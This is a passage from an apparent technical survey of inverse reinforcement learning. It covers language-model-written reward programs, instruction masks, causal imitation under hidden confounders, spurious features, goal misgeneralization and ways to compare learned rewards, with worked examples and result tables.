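| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
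| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE beat both adversarial methods on Ant, although its lead over GAIL was within the variation between runs. The differences on Hopper and Walker were also small compared with this variation. On Humanoid, GRACE trailed by about 600 to 700 points. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model was poor at reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe this robot. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

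The BabyAI results look stronger. GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000, yet GRACE's success rate was at least as high on all 20 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
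| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Sort two balls into the correct rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GRACE could do better than the true reward because the true reward came only at the end of the task, while GRACE's programs also rewarded progress. But the comparison with GAIL was uneven, because GRACE's programs read a grid of codes for each object's type, colour and condition, while GAIL's reward model had to work from images. GRACE therefore started with the kind of components that Levine and colleagues' methods needed, and its language model only had to combine them.

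Sapora and colleagues designed the three tasks marked "new" so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data. Two were so hard that even the true reward rarely led to success, so we can learn little from them about GRACE's rewards. On the third, GRACE's success rate was less than half that of the true reward.

The demonstrations did contribute information, however. Sapora and colleagues report that, with eight negative trajectories per task, the programs' accuracy on new trajectories rose from 0.59 with one expert trajectory to 1.00 with eight. Negative trajectories mattered less, since accuracy was still 0.95 with eight expert trajectories and only one negative trajectory.

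In a test on phone tasks, GRACE learned rewards from recordings of people setting a timer, starting a stopwatch and pausing one, with 8 to 12 recordings per task. An agent then practised these tasks in the AndroidWorld simulator. Its average success rate stayed between 68% and 72% throughout training, both with GRACE's rewards and with the true ones. Training barely changed the success rate even with the true rewards, so this test is weak evidence that GRACE's rewards were good.

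### What reading the code can reveal

An accuracy of 1.00 means that a program ranks every expert state above every negative state, but many wrong goals can pass this test. The negative examples for the phone tasks came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar, so a program that only recognised the clock app would also have scored 1.00.

GRACE made errors of this kind in BabyAI. In the task with two doors, it often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. In the sorting task, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where they landed. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative trajectory would easily correct either error, but first a person has to notice the error or a trained policy has to happen to reveal it.

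Readable code has an advantage over a neural network because a user could find the rules they disagree with and change them. For example, the published program for setting a timer gives a small reward for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit, and 100 for the right time. It gives the 100 even if nobody has started the timer. If it finds no duration in the instruction, it assumes 60 seconds.

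Code is harder to check when its inputs have no obvious meaning. The published program for Hopper refers to state components by number, and its comments justify the rules with reasons such as "expert states are typically negative". This describes a statistical difference between the expert and the learner, not a goal. Another comment is wrong: it describes a strong bonus for negative values of component 0, but the code subtracts reward for them. In total, the code subtracts 2.5 points for a value of −1 and 2 points for a value of +1. The program still led to policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, so good performance didn't show that the explanation was correct.

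### Programs that guide learning without setting the goal

It is safer to use a learned program to speed up learning while something else defines success. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, FLORA, which learns from five video demonstrations. FLORA tracks points on the robot's gripper and the relevant objects. A language model is given the task's name and writes a program that estimates progress from the positions of these points. A numerical search tunes the program's thresholds and weights. The program scores well if its output matches another language model's labels for the stages of the task, if its progress estimate rises over time, and if the resulting reward rarely penalises a demonstrated step.

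FLORA adds the estimate to the task's own success signal only as potential-based shaping, so a mistaken program can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. On a real robot arm, FLORA's policy opened a box in 20 of 20 attempts after 20 minutes of training, compared with 8 of 20 for a policy trained with a neural network reward model. After an hour, it unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts, while the alternatives never succeeded.

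Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network that received the same tracked points. The network followed the progress of successful runs slightly better (a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the program). But it was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random runs, where its correlation with the correct order was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program. Both had learned only from successes, so the program's form seems to have supplied some information about failure that the demonstrations lacked. When the objects started in unfamiliar positions, the program's advantage in ranking shrank to 0.57 against 0.52.

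### Masking what an instruction makes irrelevant

The second use of language models starts from a full list of components and narrows it down. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction. Their robot arm hands over a mug, and 19 numbers describe the state. A language model receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each one as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask is:

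| Part of the state | Mask |
|---|---|
| Position of the robot's hand (3 numbers) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Orientation of the hand (9 numbers) | all 0 |
| Position of the person (3 numbers) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Position of the laptop (3 numbers) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Height of the table (1 number) | 0 |

The reward r(s|ℓ) is a neural network that receives the state s and the instruction ℓ. During training, Hwang and colleagues add random noise between 0 and 1 to one component at a time and penalise the network if its output changes when it shouldn't:

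L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾|ℓ) − r(s|ℓ)|

Here mⱼ is the mask for component j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise in that component. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the penalty for relevant components. The full objective is

L_IRL + λ L_mask

where L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

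If the reward were a weighted sum of the components, the average penalty for each irrelevant component would be half the size of its weight. Suppose the person always stood near the laptop during the demonstrations, and the network gave the person's sideways position a weight of 0.4. This would add 0.2 to the loss for every state, while a weight on the laptop's position would add nothing. Levine and colleagues' GPIRL also pushed the relevance of unhelpful components towards zero, but it identified those components from the demonstrations alone.

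Replacing irrelevant components with zeros is simpler than using the penalty, but the network loses information it needs if the mask wrongly marks a component as irrelevant. With the penalty, the network can still use that component if doing so explains the demonstrations well enough.

### How much the masks helped

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who cared about up to five features, such as distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. For each feature, a person wanted more, wanted less or didn't care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 combinations after excluding the one where the person cares about none of the features. The researchers measured how often the learned reward gave the better of two new paths the higher score.

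Masked IRL performed as well as the same network without masks, or up to 15% better. The network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform equally well. Replacing components with zeros worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The robot then used each learned reward to choose among recorded paths. Compared with using no masks, the language model's masks reduced the shortfall between the chosen path and the best one by 44.8%, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

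People often give vaguer instructions, such as "Stay away". In that case, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path, much as in ALGAE, and suggests what the person meant. Its suggestions included the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. The clearer instructions then led to better masks overall:

| Instruction | Marked components that were relevant | Relevant components that were marked |
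|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by the language model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

The small fall in the last column matters because missing a relevant component trains the reward to ignore something the person cares about. Masked IRL with clarified instructions still had a 21.4% higher win rate than the network without masks had with vague instructions. But Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and a robot could not identify that round without already knowing what people meant.

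Even with a perfect mask, the network can learn to avoid the laptop's usual side of the desk instead of the laptop itself, because it needs only the position of the hand to do so. The researchers reduced this problem by using 20 arrangements of the objects in simulation.

A mask can also suppress preferences that a person shows but doesn't mention. Someone who asks the robot to stay away from the laptop probably also wants the mug upright, and may hold it upright in every demonstration. The mask marks the hand's orientation as irrelevant, so training penalises the network for learning that preference. The simulated instructions named the features that mattered, so the experiments did not test this case.

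### When the expert's goal is unusual

General knowledge is most useful when the demonstrations fit several explanations, but this is also when the answer depends most on what people usually want. Suppose an expert carrying coffee always avoids the left side of a desk, where the laptop is. A language model might assign a 95% probability to the expert protecting the laptop and 5% to the expert wanting to keep the left side clear. Both explanations predict the same path, so more demonstrations at this desk would not change these probabilities.

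Suppose the laptop moves to the right and the expert still avoids the left. If this demonstration is ten times as likely under the left-side explanation as under the laptop explanation, the odds in favour of the laptop fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1. After another such demonstration, the odds are about 5:1 in favour of the left side. A strong prior is not a serious problem if the demonstrations are varied and the learner considers the right explanation. But if the language model never proposes that explanation, the learner effectively gives it zero probability, which no demonstration can raise.

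ALGAE and GRACE partly address this by prompting the language model again with examples that the current reward gets wrong. This helps only if the error shows up in the data and the language model can propose the right feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's prior matches the behaviour the person wants.

The experiments provide little evidence about experts with unusual goals. GRACE's experts mostly performed familiar tasks, such as walking, opening doors and setting timers. Some simulated people in Masked IRL had more unusual goals, such as keeping a mug of coffee close to a laptop, but they stated these goals explicitly in their instructions.

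## When the expert acts on information that was not recorded

A language model might guess that doctors choose a treatment by blood pressure, but it cannot supply the readings if nobody recorded them. In the hospital example of Benac and colleagues, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and B to the rest. Suppose that the readings are missing and nothing else in the data is related to blood pressure, so that all patients look alike. Ordinary IRL then infers that the reward for B is higher by log 3, or 1.10, because a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1 and that reward difference would choose B three times as often as A.

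There are two obvious ways to use the result, and both harm patients:

| Policy | Patients who get the right treatment |
|---|---|
| The doctors' own choices | 100% |
| Always give B, which maximises the inferred reward | 75% |
| Give A to a random quarter, which copies the doctors' frequencies | 62.5% |

The random policy reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly but performs worst. Better features or more records would not help, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes the two groups of patients.

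Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe the underlying distinction as one between seeing and doing. The record shows what happened to patients whom a doctor had selected for treatment A, but not what would happen if someone gave A without checking blood pressure. Blood pressure here is a hidden context, information that the expert used but that is missing from the learner's data. It is also called an unobserved confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

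### When the record makes up for what is missing

Hidden context does not always prevent imitation. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns. Three numbers describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn sounds when an odd number of them are 1. The driver scores 1 by reacting exactly when the horn sounds, and 0 otherwise.

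The driver can hear the horn and always scores 1. A self-driving car without a microphone can do equally well if it has cameras on all sides, because the three numbers determine whether the horn sounds. If the car has no side camera, it sees only two of the numbers, and the horn is equally likely to sound or not whatever their values. Every policy based on what the car can observe then scores 0.5 on average.

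The example is artificial, since real traffic usually gives some clue to what a missing camera would show. But it illustrates that the learner needs only enough recorded information to replace the part of the expert's information that affects the reward.

### A test based on causes

For a single decision, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out exactly when this is possible. Their test uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and includes the hidden variables. It works as follows:

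1. Delete all arrows leading out of the action. Any connection that remains between the action and the reward is not an effect of the action.
2. Look for a set of recorded variables, none of them affected by the action, that blocks every remaining connection once their values are fixed.
3. If such a set exists, copy how often the expert takes each action for each combination of those values.

The resulting policy has the same reward distribution as the expert, even though nobody has specified the reward. If no such set exists, imitation fails in at least one environment consistent with the diagram.

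In the hospital, blood pressure connects the treatment to the outcome and no recorded variable blocks the connection, so the test fails. The self-driving car passes with all its cameras, because the horn is connected to the reward only through the traffic, but it fails without the side camera. If the doctors had chosen whichever treatment was closer, and closeness affected the outcome only through that choice, copying how often they chose each treatment would have been enough.

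Adding recorded variables can also spoil imitation. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the tail light of the car ahead is on, which is half the time. The road is also wet half the time, independently of the light. The data record neither the light nor whether the road is wet, but they do include a car in the next lane, which brakes exactly when the light is on and the road is wet. The driver always brakes when this car does, and a third of the time when it does not.

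A learner that copies these frequencies will brake on two-thirds of wet stretches and one-third of dry ones, while the driver braked on half of each. If the reward depends on both braking and the road surface, the learner's results will differ from the driver's. A learner that ignored the other car and braked at random half the time would match the driver's results exactly. Fixing the other car's behaviour creates a link between the light and the road.

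Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case with real highway traffic data. The difference between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the learner used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 when it also used the braking of a neighbouring car.

Even when the test fails, the data may include a later result through which the action affects the reward. If the learner can predict how its actions would change that result, it can choose a policy that gives the result the same distribution as in the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy also reproduces the expert's rewards.

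### Several decisions in a row

Kumor and colleagues extended the test to sequences of decisions. They start with the last decision and work backwards. Each check assumes that the learner, not the expert, will make all later decisions. An action also passes if the later decisions prevent it from affecting the reward. A learner can therefore make an unavoidable mistake early and still match the expert, provided it can make up for it later. As with a single decision, the learner is guaranteed to match the expert if and only if the test succeeds.

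Checking each decision separately would not be enough. Suppose someone tosses two coins. The expert sees the first coin and says "heads" or "tails" to match it. A recorded signal then shows whether the two coins differ, and the expert presses a button if they do. The score is 1 if the two actions together correctly indicate the second coin, and 0 otherwise. The expert always scores 1, because the first coin and the signal together determine the second coin.

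The learner sees the signal, so it can copy the expert's second action perfectly. But it does not see the first coin, so its first action carries no information about that coin. The signal alone gives no information about the second coin either, and the learner scores 0.5 whatever it does.

### Inferring a reward with hidden context

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this analysis to learners that infer a reward. In one of their examples, ordinary IRL fails even though the expert is optimal. A driver again scores 1 by reacting exactly when a horn sounds. A drone records the traffic but not the horn or the wind, and the traffic variable is 1 when either the horn or the wind is present, but not both. Since the driver never makes a mistake, the average score in the data is 1 for every combination of traffic and action.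 A constant reward therefore fits perfectly, but it gives the learner no reason to prefer any action, and the learner scores 0.5.

To guard against such errors, Ruan and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss:

min over π, max over M, of E_M[Y] − E_M[Y | π]

Here Y is the reward, and M is any model of the environment that agrees with both the causal diagram and the demonstrations. The first average is the expert's reward under M, and the second is the learner's. If the result is zero or below, the learner's policy does at least as well as the expert's in every such model.

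Searching through all possible models is impractical, so Ruan and colleagues find a set of variables that passes the test for sequences but would fail it if any variable were removed. They prove that the value of any policy using this set is a sum of rewards for the recorded variables and actions, each multiplied by how often they occur under the policy. Standard methods, including GAIL, can then solve the problem.

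Unlike copying, this approach can outperform a poor expert if the learner knows something about the reward. In another example, an expert who acts at random scores 0.5, but a learner that knows only that acting raises the reward in light traffic and lowers it in heavy traffic can score 1. In a test based on real driving data, causal IRL did best, copying based on the causal test matched the expert, and ordinary copying and IRL did worse.

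The method protects performance but does not recover the expert's reward. It considers rewards that are averaged over the hidden context and plans for the least favourable one. In the hospital example, such a reward could represent how good treatment A is for an average patient, but not how its value depends on blood pressure.

### When the hidden context changes

Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can observe the context when it acts but has demonstrations that omit it. In the hospital example, this would be a new clinic that measures blood pressure but has only the old records. The records show that a quarter of patients received A, so the learner looks for a rule that gives each blood-pressure group one treatment and matches this share:

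| New patients with low blood pressure | Matching rule | Patients treated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | A for low, B for high | 100% |
| 75% | A for high, B for low | 0% |

The second clinic cannot tell from the records that its patients differ from the hospital's. Even if the patients were similar, the clinic may not be able to tell which rule is correct. If half the patients in both places had low blood pressure, both rules would match the records, and one of them would be wrong for every patient.

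Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that such a reversal is possible whenever the context affects the reward but not the transitions, there are at least as many contexts as actions, and the change in context is unknown. The learner can then match the demonstrations and still end up with the worst possible policy. If the context affects the transitions but not the reward, any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal, as long as the data include every context the learner will meet. If the context affects both, the recorded states may contain clues to it, so the difficulty is between that of the other two cases.

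Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, showed in July 2026 how hard such problems are to notice in advance. In one of their simulations, an ant-like robot walks through a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During training, learners that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better. Then the researchers changed the wind. In a second simulation, a humanoid robot had a sensor disturbed by earth tremors. These are some of the success rates after the change:

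| Robot and maze | Expert | IQ-Learn with the disturbed sensor | IQ-Learn without it | Copying without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 84.3% | 77.9% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0% | 58.9% | 39.8% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 2.4% | 19.1% | 10.4% |

The learners could not observe the ant's direction or the humanoid's exact movement, so successful imitation was not guaranteed. They succeeded anyway because the other measurements were informative enough. To handle tasks of 1,000 steps or more, Tagor and colleagues applied the causal test to a short window of time and reused the result throughout the task. Windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best.

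The researchers knew the causal diagram because they had built the simulations. For real tasks, someone has to supply the diagram, and Ruan, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that it is not always available.

### Context the expert sees and noise that nobody sees

Some hidden influences are unknown to the expert too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline pricing as an example. Experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events. Operating costs then push the actual price up or down, but the experts do not know these costs when they decide. The dataset contains neither kind of information. The recorded action is therefore

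aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

where sₜ is the recorded state, uₜ is the context that only the expert sees, and eₜ is noise with an average of zero.

Past prices may reveal the season, so the learner should use them to estimate uₜ. But recent prices also reflect cost changes that still affect the current price. A learner that predicts each price from the full history learns to reproduce this noise as if it were part of the experts' policy.

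Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one time is unrelated to the noise k or more steps earlier. They then look for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where hₜ is the history up to time t. The policy can use the full history, but its errors must average to zero given only the older part. This works because the older history helps to predict the current situation but says nothing about the current noise. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

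Over T steps, the learner does at most T²(cεν + 2δ) worse than the expert. Here ε is the error in solving the equation, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c measures how much the noise disturbs the task, and δ measures how much of the expert's context cannot be inferred from the history. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not δ, just as they cannot reduce teaching risk.

In a simulated pricing task with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, this method came closest to the expert. A method that dealt only with the noise did less well, and methods that ignored the noise did little better than chance, even when they used the history. As k grew, the older history became less useful, and at k = 20 the new method had lost most of its advantage.

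History can also mislead a learner once it starts to act. In the hospital records, yesterday's treatment is evidence of a patient's blood pressure because it was chosen by a doctor who knew the blood pressure, but a treatment chosen by the learner provides no such evidence. Shao and colleagues' method also assumes that the noise is added to the action and that an upper limit on k is known. They acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for many problems in healthcare, where hidden influences typically combine in more complicated ways.

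### Measuring how much may be missing

Benac and colleagues assume the doctors chose almost optimally, and ask how much the reward would have to vary between patients to explain the recorded decisions. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, does not imitate the doctors or reconstruct the missing measurements, and it needs no causal diagram.

Each recorded trajectory n, such as one patient's stay, has its own set of adjustments zₙ. The aim is to

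minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σₙ,ₜ d(aₙₜ, π(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ

where xₙₜ is the recorded state, aₙₜ is the expert's action, and d measures how badly the policy π predicts that action. The limit ζ sets how closely the policy must fit. If all the adjustments are zero, this is ordinary IRL.

The size of zₙ would be meaningless if the learner could multiply it by an arbitrary factor inside the reward, because it could then make zₙ as small as it liked. Benac and colleagues prevent this by adding the adjustments directly to the reward:

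r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σⱼ exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖² / (2b²)) · zₙⱼₐ

The base reward r̄ is the same for every trajectory. Each adjustment zₙⱼₐ raises or lowers the reward of action a near a point cⱼ in the space of recorded states, and b sets how far its influence extends. The learner fits the model in two phases:

1. It sets all adjustments to zero and fits the base reward with maximum causal entropy IRL. This explains as much of the behaviour as the recorded data allow.
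2. It freezes the base reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. A further penalty keeps the action values for zero adjustments close to those from the first phase, so that any improvement has to come from the adjustments.

In the hospital, the first phase gives B an advantage of 1.10. An adjustment of 4.04 in favour of A then makes A 95% likely for a patient with low blood pressure, and an adjustment of 1.85 in favour of B makes B 95% likely for a patient with high blood pressure. The adjustments separate the two groups of patients but do not identify blood pressure as the reason.

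### Results in navigation, cancer treatment and intensive care

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation. The expert moves up to a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden variable. The learner sees only the expert's position. Other versions add a second turn that depends on either the same hidden variable or an independent one.

They also used a simulator in which a doctor decides each month whether to give a cancer patient chemotherapy, and real records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In these two settings, they hid some of the measurements from the learner. Accuracy is the share of expert actions that the model predicts, counted for navigation only in the regions where the hidden variable matters:

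| Setting | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation: two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer: one measurement hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements visible | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
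| Cancer: only time visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded measurements visible | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive measurements visible | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: only time visible | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results support using the size as a measure of missing information. When one hidden variable controlled both turns, adding the second turn hardly changed the size, but when the turns were independent, the size more than doubled. In intensive care, adding measurements with little relevance to the decisions made almost no difference, while adding the useful ones cut the size by more than half.

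The adjustments also show where information is missing. When only time was visible in the cancer simulator, ordinary IRL made most of its errors around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method made large adjustments near those months.

The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence, because the learner fits each trajectory's adjustments to that trajectory's own actions. The intensive-care model has 30 points and four possible actions, so it can use up to 120 adjustments for a stay with about 60 recorded decisions. The penalty keeps most of them small, but with so many adjustments available, a good fit does not show that the model has found the real reasons for the decisions.

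The sizes also depend on the assumption that the experts are nearly optimal. Doctors who had complete records but made mistakes could produce the same data, and therefore the same adjustments. With all recorded measurements visible, the average size of 5.63 in intensive care could reflect unrecorded bedside observations, errors, or differences of opinion among the doctors. Benac and colleagues suggest treating a large value as a reason to improve data collection or to be cautious about later analyses. Someone who knows the ward would still have to work out what to record.

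## Features that fit the demonstrations but not the expert's goal

Even if the data include everything the expert used, they also include things the expert ignored. Some of these may predict the expert's actions as well as the real reasons do. A feature that predicts the behaviour in the data but plays no part in the expert's reward is called spurious. A learner that relies on one can look accurate until it encounters situations where the feature is no longer correlated with the real reason.

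### Two rewards with the same likelihood

Suppose the coffee robot can cross the left or right half of a desk. In all 20 demonstrations, a laptop sits on a rubber mat in the left half. The expert crosses on the right 18 times and on the left twice. The learner has one feature for passing above the laptop and another for passing above the mat.

If the only penalty is c for passing above the laptop, a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1 crosses on the right with probability e^c/(1 + e^c). The best fit is c = log 9 = 2.20, which makes this probability 90%. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is then 18 log 0.9 + 2 log 0.1 = −6.50. A penalty of 2.20 for passing above the mat gives exactly the same likelihood, and more demonstrations with this layout would not change that.

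Now someone moves the mat to the right half and leaves the laptop where it is:

| Reward | Prediction with both on the left | Prediction with the mat on the right |
|---|---|---|
| −2.20 above the laptop | Right, 90% | Right, 90% |
| −2.20 above the mat | Right, 90% | Left, 90% |
| −1.10 above each | Right, 90% | Either side, 50% |

A robot that maximises the second reward now carries coffee over the laptop every time. Maximum-entropy IRL finds the third reward if both weights start at zero, because the two features always receive the same update. That reward gives the robot no reason to protect the laptop rather than the mat.

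The learner's teaching risk is zero here because its list includes the laptop feature. But that guarantees good performance only on the original desk, where all three rewards work. A demonstration with the new layout would help much more, because the expert is nine times as likely to cross on the right under the laptop reward as under the mat reward.

A learned reward can also be too narrow. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) point out that a robot may learn to avoid laptops when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. Their method uses a language model to infer the broader intention and match new objects to familiar ones. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, it chose the better of two paths more often than methods that matched objects by appearance or by name.

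### Causal confusion when copying actions

The best-known example of a spurious feature in imitation learning is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns to predict the driver's actions from camera images can do well by braking only when the light is on. When the network drives the car, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until the car brakes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this causal misidentification, also known as causal confusion.

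"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games in which some learners could see the expert's previous action. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action predicts the next one well. But learners that saw it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners that didn't, or failed completely. In Pong, seeing the previous action improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the learner's score.

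De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in the video game GTA V, where the extra information was the car's recent path:

| Input | Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead image and recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Overhead image only | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The learner with more information predicted the expert better and drove worse, although the number of collisions varied widely.

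These learners copied actions and did not infer a reward. A reward learner that runs its own policy can correct some of these errors, because a car that never brakes soon visits different states from the expert's. In the control task with a simulated hopping robot, GAIL overcame the confusion after about 1,500 practice runs. But running the policy would not reveal the error in the mat reward, because that reward produces the right behaviour on the original desk.

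### Learning to run right instead of seeking the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when it receives the true reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun by ordinary reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. An agent starts on the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training.

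The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent collected the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

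Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in other games. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

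A learner that watched an expert play the CoinRun training levels would have even less information than these agents, because it would not see the reward. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end of the level would explain the expert equally well. The experiments do not show how often IRL would choose the wrong one, since this depends on its features and assumptions. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt a wrong goal more readily if it is simpler than the true one or gives more frequent feedback.

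### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested learned rewards directly. They used preference comparisons instead of demonstrations: each example stated which of two simulated runs was better. The runs ranged from expert behaviour to random actions, and the true reward determined every answer. After training reward networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, the researchers trained policies on the learned rewards:

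| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the main fault was in the reward, not in the policy training.

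In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every run. The learned reward used the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, which kept falling after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, speed happened to be slightly correlated with success, and the robot learned to spin its arm very fast. The comparisons included no spinning that fast, so high accuracy on them didn't reveal the problem.

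Results were better on a simulated running task, where the true reward depends mainly on speed. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward was roughly right.

Demonstrations usually contain only good runs, so they provide less direct evidence about what to avoid than Tien and colleagues' comparisons, which included many bad runs. However, methods such as AIRL also use runs from their own policies.

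Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested AIRL in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall. The policy that AIRL trained alongside a state-only reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained on the finished AIRL reward scored −27.3, while one trained on a reward learned from preference comparisons scored −5.6. As with Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring robot, the agent imitated the expert well even though the learned reward was bad, but the AIRL result does not show that a spurious feature was responsible.

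### Testing a learned reward

The easiest test of a learned reward is whether it predicts held-out actions, but these usually have the same spurious correlations as the training data. Tien and colleagues found that a reward with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons could lead to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

Another test is to train a new policy on the reward and examine its behaviour, which can expose errors such as the spinning arm. But the policy may behave badly because its training went wrong, even if the reward is good. A bad reward can also produce good behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who likes A best, then B, then C. If the learner ranks them A, C, B, its agent still goes to A, and the error appears only when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C instead of B.

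Changing the environment can reveal this kind of error only if the true and learned rewards then lead to different behavior. For example, moving the mat would reveal that the learned reward depends on it, but repainting the desk would not.

If the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, one can compare the two rewards directly. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first removes any potential shaping, since this does not affect behaviour:

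C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from chosen distributions. Suppose shaping lowers the reward of every step out of s by 5. The first term then falls by 5. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which also falls by 5, so the change cancels. The other two terms remove the effect of shaping at s′ and any constant.

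EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement.

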